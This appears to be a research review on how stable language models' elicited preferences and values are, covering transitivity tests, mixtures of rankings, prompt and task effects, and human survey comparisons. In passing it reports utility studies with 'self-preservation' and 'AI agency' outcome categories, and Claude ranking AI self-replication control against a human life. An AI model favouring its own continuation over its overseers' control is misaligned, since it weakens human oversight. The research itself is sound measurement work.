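Chawla and colleagues first tested whether the models' choices follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses $i$ over $j$ 70% of the time and $j$ over $k$ 80% of the time, it should choose $i$ over $k$ at least 80% of the time. If it chooses $i$ over $k$ only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. They averaged the shortfalls over all sets of three items and compared the result with 1,000 data sets simulated from a single ranking plus random variation. The real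 shortfalls were significantly larger for nearly every model and task. They were still larger when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so switching between prompts cannot fully explain them.

The test doesn't rule out every model with a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues state that all such models obey the rule, including Thurstone's, but that holds for Thurstone's model only if every outcome has the same variance, and Mazeika and colleagues let the variances differ. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with variances of 0.02, 0.02 and 2. Thurstone's model then predicts a choice of $x$ over $y$ 99% of the time but of $x$ over $z$ only 76% of the time, because the utility of $z$ varies so widely. These rates break the rule even though they come from a single ranking. Even with unequal variances, $x$ should be chosen over $z$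 at least as often as the less frequent of the other two choices, $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$. Rates of 90% for those two choices and 55% for $x$ over $z$ would therefore refute that version of Thurstone's model, as would a genuine cycle like the one with the athlete.

Option labels may also contribute to the shortfalls. The prompts used random letters as labels, which should stop a preference for one letter from favouring any particular item overall. But according to the published procedure, the letters were drawn once for each pair and then kept for all wordings and both orders. If one joke is always "A" and the other always "Q" when the two are compared, a preference for "A" affects that pair in every condition. Because different pairs get different letters, this would produce inconsistencies that no single ranking explains. Chawla and colleagues mention that the test could be repeated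 with fixed labels, but they concentrated on wording and order.

### How many orderings the data support

To estimate the separate rankings, Chawla and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}}+e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

Each ranking $k$ has its own scores $\theta_{ik}$ and accounts for a share $\pi_k$ of the answers. Within that share, a proportion $\alpha_k$ are coin flips, for cases where the language model cannot decide. There can be at most five rankings.

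They summarise the shares as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking supplies every answer and rises as the shares become more equal. For human answers to the self-driving car dilemmas, the shares were 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.57. The ranking with the largest share favoured children and pregnant women, and the second favoured law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives.

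The language models' results on the same dilemmas are below. The shortfall is the median excess over the simulated data when wording and order stay fixed.

| Model | Excess shortfall, in points | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 |
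| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 |

Models with more rankings are not visibly less consistent, as they generally should be if multiple rankings caused the inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B breaks the rule more than GPT-OSS 20B does, even though one ranking is enough to describe Gemma and describing GPT-OSS takes almost four. Something other than a mixture of rankings must therefore cause at least part of the inconsistency. The highest count, 4.89, is also doubtful because it is close to the limit of five, and the method became less accurate with five rankings in tests on artificial data. The estimate for Qwen 2.5 14B comes from a calculation that had not properly converged.

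Chawla and colleagues got better evidence by testing predictions. They removed all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitted both versions to the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been left out once. In most cases the version with several rankings predicted the missing pairs at least as well as the version with one, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. A pull towards "A" can't explain this, because the letters were assigned at random and those on one pair carry no information about those on another. Some of these language models probably have more than one dimension of preference. It is less certain that these dimensions form separate rankings, because a model that weighs several features of each person differently from pair to pair could also fail to fit a single ranking, and the comparison did not include that alternative.

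Finding several rankings in a model does not prove that it has several sets of values, because the method also found several on questions with correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the one with the largest share. Chawla and colleagues interpret such cases as structured confusion and the moral ones as a plurality of values, but the statistical pattern is the same in both. The distinction is difficult even within the moral cases. In one of its two main rankings for the car dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B spares pregnant women and sacrifices children in strollers, which is hard to recognise as any moral outlook. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings still lack independent confirmation, for example from the models' written reasoning.

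For a study of prompt effects, the shares matter as much as the rankings. Suppose a model follows a ranking that protects children in 60% of its answers and one that protects high-status adults in the other 40%. If a new instruction swapped these shares, the combined preference would reverse wherever the two rankings disagree, even though neither ranking had changed. Two of the four wordings in the experiment gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian for the jokes, so some of the estimated rankings may be specific to particular wordings. Estimating the shares separately for each wording would show whether they are.

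Every comparison was also a separate prompt, so the data can show that a mixture of rankings predicts the answers, but not that a model keeps to one ranking throughout a conversation. To find out, a researcher could ask a model for twenty choices in each of many separate conversations and test whether choices agree more within a conversation than between conversations. The model's earlier answers would then be part of the prompt, so the order of the questions would also have to vary.

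## The same changes tested on people

The wording of a question, the order of the options and the length of the scale can change people's answers as well as models'. Survey researchers have measured these effects in people for more than eighty years, mostly with split-ballot experiments, which give different versions of a question to random halves of a sample. Their results give some idea of how much change is normal.

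### What moves human survey answers

In an American experiment from 1940, 62% of respondents said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a comparable group said it should forbid them. Not allowing something and forbidding it are the same policy, but "forbid" sounds harsher. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, whose *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* is the standard work on such experiments, repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found a gap in the same direction.

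In their tests, offering a middle answer typically raised the share of people who took the middle position by 10 to 20 percentage points, but hardly changed the balance between the two sides among everyone else.

People tend to favour the first options in a list they read themselves and the last options in a list an interviewer reads aloud. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) connects such order effects with satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one.

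Some people also agree with almost any statement, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* cites evidence of this habit from political surveys and personality questionnaires. The habit resembles GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to give the affirmative verdict in Huang's experiments.

### Whether models shift in the same direction

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether nine models from 2023 shift their answers as people do when a survey question changes in ways like these. They also added typing errors, which people usually ignore. The models generally did not shift as people do, especially those trained on people's ratings of their replies. Even when a model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, they also shifted in response to changes that don't affect people's answers.

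The typing errors matter because a model that reacts to every change will sometimes, by chance, shift its answers in the same direction as people do. If it reacts just as much to a misspelled word, the match is weak evidence that it resembles a human respondent.

The evidence on agreement bias was weaker. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* notes that this part of the experiment used only 176 questions, which the researchers turned into yes/no questions by adding phrases such as "wouldn't you agree". A "yes" to a negative question like that is ambiguous, so the wording may partly explain why the models didn't show the human pattern.

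*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulations with language models predicted the treatment effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. The treatment in such an experiment can be a change of content, such as a new argument, and a model may predict how it affects people even if its own answers depend on typing errors.

### A preference for the last option

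Rupprecht and colleagues gave nine models 62 World Values Survey questions and applied ten kinds of change to them, including typing errors, paraphrases, reversed answer order and a missing "Don't know" option. They ran every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

The researchers expected the models to favour the first option, as people do when they read a questionnaire, but all nine chose that option more often when it moved to the end of the list. The increase was between 5% and 189% for eight of them and 2,027% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are relative increases, so the shift in percentage points can't be calculated without the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 21% of answers and a rise from 4% to 85% are both increases of about 2,000%.

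Rupprecht and colleagues compare this preference for the end of the list with the same preference among people in oral surveys. The cause may be different, because people who hear a long list can forget how it began, while a model has the whole list in its prompt. The paper is also inconsistent about how the options are numbered. In its example, each option keeps its original number, but a description elsewhere has the numbers starting again from 1. If the numbers did restart, the result would mix the effects of label and position. In Huang's later experiments, some models favoured the first option and others the last, so a general preference for the end of the list is unlikely.

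In the same study, reversing the options left the distribution of answers exactly the same on 69% of the questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and none for Llama 3.2 1B. Larger models were generally more stable, although Mistral 7B reached 68%. Combining a paraphrase with reversed options was the most disruptive change for all but one of the models.

An exact match is a strict standard. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 98% of the time and one other answer the other 2% of the time. Two batches of 25 runs with the same prompt would match exactly only about 46% of the time. The smaller models also varied more from run to run, so part of their apparent sensitivity is random variation.

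Adding a middle option moved the average answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B towards the centre of the scale. This resembles the human result, but the shift is nearly automatic, because any answer that moves from one side to the new middle option pulls the average inwards. Removing "Don't know" had little effect on the larger models. The experiment included no people, so all its comparisons with human behaviour rely on earlier surveys that asked other questions.

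### Identical instructions for people and models

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested people and models with the same changes to text classification instructions. Respondents rated how offensive a text was or chose the emotion it expressed, and the researchers altered the wording of the instruction and the labels.

Ten people recruited online judged each text under each of ten versions of the instruction, with different people for each version of a task. Five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, gave 100 answers per text and version. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the answers to the altered and the original instruction. For the models, it shows the lowest and highest of the five averages.

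| Change | People, offensiveness | Models, offensiveness | People, emotion | Models, emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different conjunction | 0.31 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.32 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Labels in another order | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 | 0.29 | 0.12–0.25 |
| Typing errors in the labels | 0.29 | 0.09–0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14–0.35 |
| A different set of labels | 0.35 | 0.35–0.57 | 0.44 | 0.35–0.48 |

Across all the versions tested on both groups, the average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The figure for people is probably higher mainly because samples of only ten answers inflate the divergence. Li and colleagues make this point, and put more weight on how much the divergence varied between changes. Its standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models.

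The first row of the table is a rough baseline, since changing a conjunction should not affect anyone's judgement. Reversing the labels of the offensiveness scale raised the human figure only 0.01 above this baseline, but it raised the figure for every model, in one case from 0.10 to 0.48. Typing errors in the labels also had little effect on people and a larger effect on models. Using a different set of labels noticeably affected both.

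However, the smaller changes also affected people's answers. In significance tests, reversed labels changed their offensiveness ratings, and misspelled labels changed their choice of emotion. These tests treat all the answers as independent, but each person judged about 20 texts. One unusually strict rater can therefore shift about 20 answers and make an effect look more certain than it is.

Some of the shift that new label sets caused in both people and models is a reasonable response to a changed question. The altered offensiveness scale had a different number of steps, so respondents could not always give their old answer. The new emotion labels were synonyms of the old ones, but "anger" and a near-synonym may cover slightly different cases.

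None of this work measured values. The results make it plausible that models depend more than people do on the order and spelling of labels, but the gap could be quite different for questions about family or authority. The five models tested are also much smaller or older than current frontier systems.

### Many people answering once, one model answering many times

Split-ballot experiments compare the averages of two groups of people, while most of the model studies compare one model's answers to both versions.

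Suppose 100 people could answer both versions of a question without remembering the first. After the rewording, 20 switch from "agree" to "disagree" and 15 switch the other way. A split-ballot experiment would find a shift of about five points, because the opposite changes cancel out, but the flip rate is 35%. If researchers tested a model on 100 questions and found the same pattern of switches, they would report the 35%, and the model would seem far less stable than people.

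Running a model many times does not solve this. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) notes that a human study estimates its distributions by sampling across respondents, whereas a single model defines a probability distribution over its next token. If 70 out of 100 people agree with a statement, those 70 may always agree and the other 30 always disagree. A model that agrees in 70% of its runs is one respondent giving inconsistent answers. In this sense, the 167,400 interviews in Rupprecht and colleagues' study came from nine respondents, one for each model.

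Some comparisons of people and models also test a change only on the models. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave people and models the same short descriptions to rate, in the same language and almost the same wording. To guard against position bias, it also gave the models a version with the answer scale reversed. It did not give this version to people, so it does not show how they would have reacted to the reversed scale.

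Human averages can also hide people with no settled opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the same people's later answers. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real attitude and answered anyway. Later researchers proposed that people hold several relevant considerations and answer from whichever comes to mind, which is similar to the idea that a model's answers combine several rankings.

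Averaging across raters does not always remove such inconsistency. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from data on how harmful people find various prompts, the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of the prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The human average is therefore a somewhat noisy standard for judging models.

### How stable one person's values are

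Retest data on value questionnaires are a closer match, because they compare people's answers with their own earlier answers. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites an average retest correlation of 0.65 for the Schwartz Value Survey, which predates the portrait questionnaire, and 0.64 in another study of Schwartz's ten basic values. Both are below the 0.70 to 0.90 that *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives as a common benchmark for established human questionnaires.

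Correlations over several years are only slightly lower. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 adults for three years and described value priorities as highly stable, except that women's conservation values became less stable after age 50. According to Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*, a secondary account, the correlations were between 0.58 and 0.60, and an Italian study found an average of 0.57 over two years. The questionnaires differed, but the figures suggest that much of the inconsistency comes from measurement error rather than changes in people's values.

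These correlations are still not directly comparable with those for a model's value ranking. A retest correlation for benevolence shows whether people who score higher than others on benevolence do so again later, while the stability of a ranking concerns the order of values within one person. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* measures the two separately. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues also distinguish several types of stability in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, a study of 465 students who answered a revised portrait questionnaire four times. On average, the students came to place more value on protecting nature and on having power over others, but an average can rise like this without changing how the students rank relative to one another.

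A simple model shows how far the two correlations can differ. Let a person's score for a value be the sum of its average importance to everyone, that person's own deviation from the average, and noise on the day. Call the variances of these parts $M$, $U$ and $E$. Then

$$r_{\text{across people}} = \frac{U}{U+E}, \qquad r_{\text{within a person}} = \frac{M+U}{M+U+E}$$

With invented variances of $M = 1$, $U = 0.65$ and $E = 0.35$, the correlation across people is 0.65, but a person's two sets of scores correlate at about 0.83. The second figure is higher because most people rank some values similarly, such as benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. For the same reason, the scores of two strangers would correlate at 0.50. A model whose value scores correlate at 0.80 between two prompts is therefore not more stable than people whose retest correlation is 0.65.

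*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) provides the nearest human equivalent to a rewording test. It had 100 people answer all 57 items of a value questionnaire and divided the items into three parallel blocks, so that each person's values could be scored from three sets of questions. Agreement between single blocks, measured with an intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across four broad value dimensions. With all three blocks combined, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.94. Average scores still differed between blocks by up to 0.37 points on the rating scale.

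Different items vary more in meaning than paraphrases do, which should lower the agreement. Answering everything in one sitting should raise it, because people's moods and circumstances change little. These correlations also compare people with one another, so they do not measure how stable each person's ranking is.

For models, consistency between repeated measurements depends heavily on how many answers go into each score. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) examined three questionnaire items that 50 models had answered twice under identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5% of the valid pairs, with a correlation of 0.55. The models' average scores on a set of 35 items correlated at 0.915 between two questionnaires that contained those items and used the same answer scale.

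*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports even higher correlations between runs, of at least 0.965, for scales such as boldness and deference. It warns that this is not equivalent to human retest reliability, because people bring memories, moods and new circumstances to the second session. A model that starts a fresh conversation with the same prompt brings none of these, so its averaged scores can be steadier than a person's when the prompt stays the same and still change when a researcher reverses the order of the answers.

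## Stable answers under a change of task, and their link to behaviour

A surface test changes the labels or wording of a prompt but not the task, which is still to fill in a questionnaire or choose between two listed outcomes. In ordinary use, a model is more likely to be drafting an article or giving advice, where its values matter only if the text has to take a side. A model that ranks Brazil above Canada under every set of option labels may not do so when writing a travel script, and the ranking may not affect anything else it does.

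Kovač and colleagues studied rank-order stability across conversation contexts in *Stick to your role!* (2024), but later forced-choice studies mostly did not examine it. Mazeika and colleagues did put a software problem before their questions, but the problem was unrelated to the choice.

### The same choice inside a post, an essay or a script

Trhlik and colleagues gave models the same forced choices inside different writing tasks. A line above the two options assigned the task, which was a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A line below them instructed the model to reason within that task before choosing. A neutral version left out the writing task. The model could use up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing. Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made more than 1.2 million choices in two experiments.

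One experiment compared 15 countries in pairs on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has cooler people or better vibes. The other two, on democracy and life expectancy, can be checked against published indicators. Every pair appeared in both orders, 20 times per task.

For each model and question, the researchers tested whether any two tasks led to different choices. Of the 300 comparisons, 37% showed a statistically significant difference (40% on the subjective questions, 31% on the others). Significant differences were most common for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 33 out of 60, and least common for Llama-3.1-8B, with 15.

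Every model also ranked Global South countries higher in vlog scripts, and Global North countries higher in the neutral version, than it did on average over the five tasks. On subjective questions, the gap between the two groups' average ranks shifted by an average of 1.9 places. This matters for an earlier audit by Kerche, Zook and Graham, who concluded from 20.3 million queries without a writing task that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues did not test the same model, but all five of theirs leaned further north on the neutral question than on average, and three of the five favoured the Global South on subjective questions.

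### Comparing a new task with a paraphrase

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether rewording could do the same by repeating the country experiment with paraphrased instructions, but only on Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows the effects of paraphrase and task on that model.

| Measure | Paraphrase | Change of task |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with significantly different choices | 10% (3 of 30) | 37% (22 of 60) |
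| Comparisons with a significantly different rank for a country | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Average shift in a country's rank, out of 15 | 0.36 places | 1.03 places |
| Largest change in the North–South gap, subjective questions | 0.33 places | 2.01 places |

The top row is the weakest evidence. At the usual 5% threshold, 30 comparisons without any real effect would still produce three or more significant results about 19% of the time, so the paraphrase may have had no effect on the choices. The share of significant results also doesn't measure the size of an effect. When the same model had to answer without reasoning, the number of significant differences between tasks rose from 22 to 41, although the North–South gap moved less. Its answers had become more consistent, which made small shifts easier to detect.

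The rank shifts are more informative, but the two figures behind the threefold difference cover different questions. The paraphrase figure averages over all six questions, while the task figure covers only the four subjective ones, where both kinds of change have more effect. If paraphrasing had never moved a country on the two objective questions, the average shift from paraphrasing on the subjective ones would be 0.54 places. The ratio for the subjective questions is therefore at least 1.9, and probably below 3.

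Changing the temperature gives something close to a retest baseline. Rankings at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8 differed from those at 1.0 by 0.20 to 0.22 places per country, so random variation could account for more than half of the paraphrase shift but only a small part of the task shift.

The paraphrase was also mild. The new wording included instructions such as "You are producing a news article", and the researchers didn't change the countries or the questions about them. A stronger rewording might have moved the ranking further. The comparison does show that the task effect doesn't depend on one particular wording, because it appeared again under the paraphrased instructions, with 31 significant differences out of 60.

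### Broad categories keep their order

The other experiment used 50 outcomes from six categories: money, human lives, animals, AI agency, self-preservation and world events. The models compared every pair, and Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstonian utility model for each task.

Between tasks, the rankings of the 50 outcomes had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96. The broad order held, with nuclear war near the bottom and lives saved above small sums of money. But randomly shuffling the outcomes within five blocks, as in the earlier example, would also give 0.96, so the correlations within categories matter more. Averaged over models and pairs of tasks, these ranged from 0.88 for human lives to 0.96 for AI agency and world events. Most of the order within categories therefore also held, though not for every model and pair of tasks. In Qwen's ranking of the 14 outcomes about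 human lives, the correlation fell to 0.42 for the two tasks that differed most.

After correction for multiple testing, an outcome's rank changed significantly in 21.9% of the comparisons between two tasks, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. The second figure is higher partly because each outcome was compared across ten pairs of tasks. The experiment had no paraphrase check, so it is unknown how much of the change a harmless rewording would have caused.

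Trhlik and colleagues single out human lives and self-preservation as unstable, and point out that these categories support the most alarming conclusions of earlier work. The evidence that self-preservation is unstable is weak, because the category has only four outcomes and three of the five models ranked them in the same order in every task. Mistral's lowest correlation was 0.40, and moving one of the four outcomes by two places is enough to produce it.

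In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one person's death, for six of seven world regions where that person might live. In vlog scripts it did so for two regions, and in the other three tasks for none. A researcher who used only one of these tasks could therefore report that the model ranks controlling AI above a human life, or that it doesn't, depending on the task.

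### What the factor of 2.47 measures

Trhlik and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between outcomes. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in every task, divided one outcome's utility by another's, and compared the largest of the five results with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. This factor was 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.68 for Claude. For the value of lives in money, the factor was 1.89.

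These rates differ from those of Mazeika and colleagues, which came from curves fitted to different numbers of lives. A ratio of two utilities depends on where zero lies, and therefore on how strongly the model's choices favour "no change". The numbers below are invented.

| Attitude to "no change" | Utility of A | Utility of B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Half a point more attractive | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
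| One point less attractive | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Outcome A stays one point above B throughout, so with unchanged variances the model would choose between them exactly as before, yet the largest ratio is twice the smallest. The same could have happened in the real data, since Mistral showed a strong preference against the status quo when writing a Reddit post. Utilities close to zero make the problem worse, because dividing by them produces very large ratios. For 5% of the outcome pairs, Mistral's rate changed by a factor of more than 155.

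Random variation also pushes the factor above 1, because one of the five estimates will always be the largest. If each ratio had a random error of about 13%, the factor would typically be around 1.36 even if the task had no effect. Qwen's factor was 1.36 when it answered without reasoning and 2.33 when it reasoned first. A factor of 2.47 is probably too large to be noise alone, but running one task twice, or paraphrasing it, would have shown how much of it was noise. The result is a good reason not to quote a single exchange rate for a model, but it is a poor estimate of how far the model's priorities moved.

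### Whether a new task should change the answer

Description invariance requires the same answer when only the labels change, but writing a Reddit post instead of a school essay changes the answer's purpose, its readers and the standard for a good answer. A writer might, without contradiction, pick Japan for an essay on interesting cultures because there is more scholarship to draw on, and Brazil for a video because it looks better on film.

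This defence works for questions of taste but not for questions of fact. Switzerland's life expectancy doesn't depend on whether it appears in a vlog or a newspaper, so a model that gives a different answer in each must be wrong in at least one. The errors on the objective questions seem to have been small, since the gap between North and South moved by only 0.4 places on average.

Human lives are the difficult case. Most people would say that the importance of preventing a death in South Asia doesn't depend on whether someone is writing an essay or a script. If a model's ranking of regions changes with the format, the format is affecting the ranking when it shouldn't, even though the task really has changed. But the model may not have been stating its own priorities. A vlog script is in the first person, so the model is writing words for the user to say. When a paraphrased instruction asks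 it to compose a Reddit post and state "which country you prefer", "you" can mean the model or the person posting. In Reddit posts, Claude moved a crash in the US housing market up its ranking, which is an odd preference for an assistant but a plausible one for a poster who can't afford a house.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects, and say that their conclusion holds either way. It does hold for predicting what a model will write, so someone worried about bias in machine-written news needs to measure it in news articles, whatever the cause. But the claim that a model has no stable values depends on the cause, because a novelist can write narrators with different values without changing their own. One could test this by letting the model finish each text and then asking it, outside the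 text, which outcome it considers better. If the answers after all five tasks agreed, the differences would come from the genre rather than from a change in the model's preferences.

Whatever the cause, the neutral question is also a task, and one that few users give a model. It produced the second most divergent rankings of outcomes, after the Reddit post, and the models' reasoning under it was formal and heavily hedged, closer to a school essay than to a vlog script. This weakens the case for treating answers to bare questions as the model's underlying values, as earlier studies did.

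### Reasoning first, and sampling instead of the top answer

Even in an ordinary survey, researchers have to decide how the model should arrive at its answer. Libovický (2026) varied two of these decisions in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. Four small models answered 143 World Values Survey questions either with a number alone or with a justification followed by the number, and either by greedy decoding (temperature 0) or by sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

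The table shows the mean squared difference between the answers and American averages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Lower values mean the answers were closer to those averages.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
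| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

On the same measure, the United States and the United Kingdom are 0.009 apart, and Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart. With reasoning and sampling, Mistral is about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, but with reasoning and greedy decoding, it is much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians.

Sampling brought every model closer to the American averages. Part of this may be because a greedy run gives one whole number per question, while the average of many samples can fall between the options, where human averages usually lie. Reasoning had a less consistent effect. With sampling, it brought three models closer to the averages and moved EuroLLM further away. With greedy decoding, it roughly doubled the distance for Mistral and Qwen, so one could not have predicted the results of all four combinations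 of decoding and reasoning by testing only one.

Libovický also checked whether models' answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's. Someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society may, for example, be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlations between all pairs of questions, across survey respondents for people and across repeated runs for a model, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. The distance between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's distance from Americans was 1.62 with reasoning and sampling, the setting in which its average answers were closest to theirs. Each run was a single conversation, so a model could see its earlier answers, which may have made its later answers depend more on them.

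These figures measure how closely models resemble people, not how stable their answers are. They still matter when judging stable answers, because a researcher using greedy decoding could get highly repeatable results that differ widely from the sampled replies most users see. Libovický recommends having the model reason before it answers and drawing dozens of samples.

### Stated values and ratings of actions

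If an elicited value is useful for predicting behaviour, it should at least predict how the model judges other people's actions. Shen and colleagues tested this with everyday scenarios that GPT-4-turbo wrote for survey questions. Each scenario has two possible actions, which express opposite answers to the question. In one scenario for the question about the importance of family, a character's spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in, and the character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby assisted living facility. Models rated how much they favoured each action, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the models' survey answers.

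The correlation between the stated values and the ratings was 0.1 to 0.3 in most cases. For two Qwen models it reached about 0.4 when the survey answers came from generated text, while for some smaller models it was negative or not significant. At 0.3, the stated values account for only 9% of the variation in the ratings. Shen and colleagues averaged the survey answers over several templates, option orders and labels, so surface effects are unlikely to be the main reason the correlation is weak.

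The scenarios may be part of the reason. Somebody who considers family very important could easily prefer assisted living for a frail parent, and a model that accounts for this will rate both actions highly. GPT-4 checked the scenarios for relevance, but the researchers did not examine all of them, and no human respondents took the same test. The ratings also show only what a model says about an action, not whether it would take it.

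### Questionnaires and everyday replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used a test closer to ordinary use. They compared eight open models' questionnaire scores for Schwartz's ten basic values with the replies the models were likely to give to 104 real queries, from requests for opinions to family dilemmas. Each query came with five possible replies, and an earlier study had established which values each reply expresses by asking 681 people how similar it was to their own thinking. Song and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce each reply and used these probabilities to rank the values.

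Two versions of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, with 40 and 21 items, gave rankings with an average correlation of 0.74. The average correlations between the questionnaires and the replies were only 0.31 and 0.28. The figures for single models ranged from −0.11 to 0.72, but each is very imprecise because it is based on only ten values. The difference between the averages is more reliable and remained significant after the researchers corrected for reply length.

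People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies and the questionnaires are related. Song and colleagues suggest that models do well on questionnaires because the items reveal what they measure. For example, any model trained to be helpful is likely to agree with a portrait of someone who thinks it important to care for others. When the researchers rewrote the items to make the target value less obvious, the models' answers to items on the same value became less consistent. If this explanation is right, a questionnaire could pass every relabelling and paraphrase test and still mainly measure whether the model recognises a socially desirable answer.

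The replies in this study were fixed in advance, so the method shows which of five texts a model assigns more probability to, not what it would write. On average, the fixed replies were fairly plausible. When the researchers ranked them together with ten replies the model had generated, the most probable of the five had a median rank of fourth out of 15.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that expressed different values, and had ten larger models choose between the actions. The models' choices correlated at 0.32 with their scores on the 40-item questionnaire, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests. The link between questionnaire scores and choices was weak in people too, so a weak link alone cannot show that a model lacks values.

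This study also shows how little surface stability can reveal. Across five wordings of the prompt, the share of choices that went to each value varied by only 2.5%, compared with 9.3% for the questionnaire scores. The choices were stable, and they still disagreed with the questionnaire. (Shares of thousands of choices are bound to be steadier than scores from a few items each, so the two percentages do not compare single answers.)

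It is less clear that the choices reveal values. The rates at which models chose each value had a correlation of at least 0.99 for every pair of models, and the average of the human participants matched the models just as closely. All ten models may have the same values, or the action written to express power may usually have been bad advice, so everyone avoided it.

### Utilities that predict choices but not effort

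In people, a strong preference is usually also a motive. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of language models, using utilities fitted to the models' forced choices. They studied seven models in four areas. One area was policies, and the other three were lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9%, so the preferences were coherent by the standards of the ranking studies.

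The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two resulting texts in both orders, without seeing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

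If the utilities worked as incentives, the texts written for a preferred outcome should win more often. The table shows how often the judges preferred the version named in the first column, excluding ties.

| Version compared | Won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Explicit demand for effort, against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
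| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, against none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Demanding effort made a detectable difference in 25 of them, which rules out the simplest objections, that the models were already writing as well as they could or that the judges could not tell good texts from better ones.

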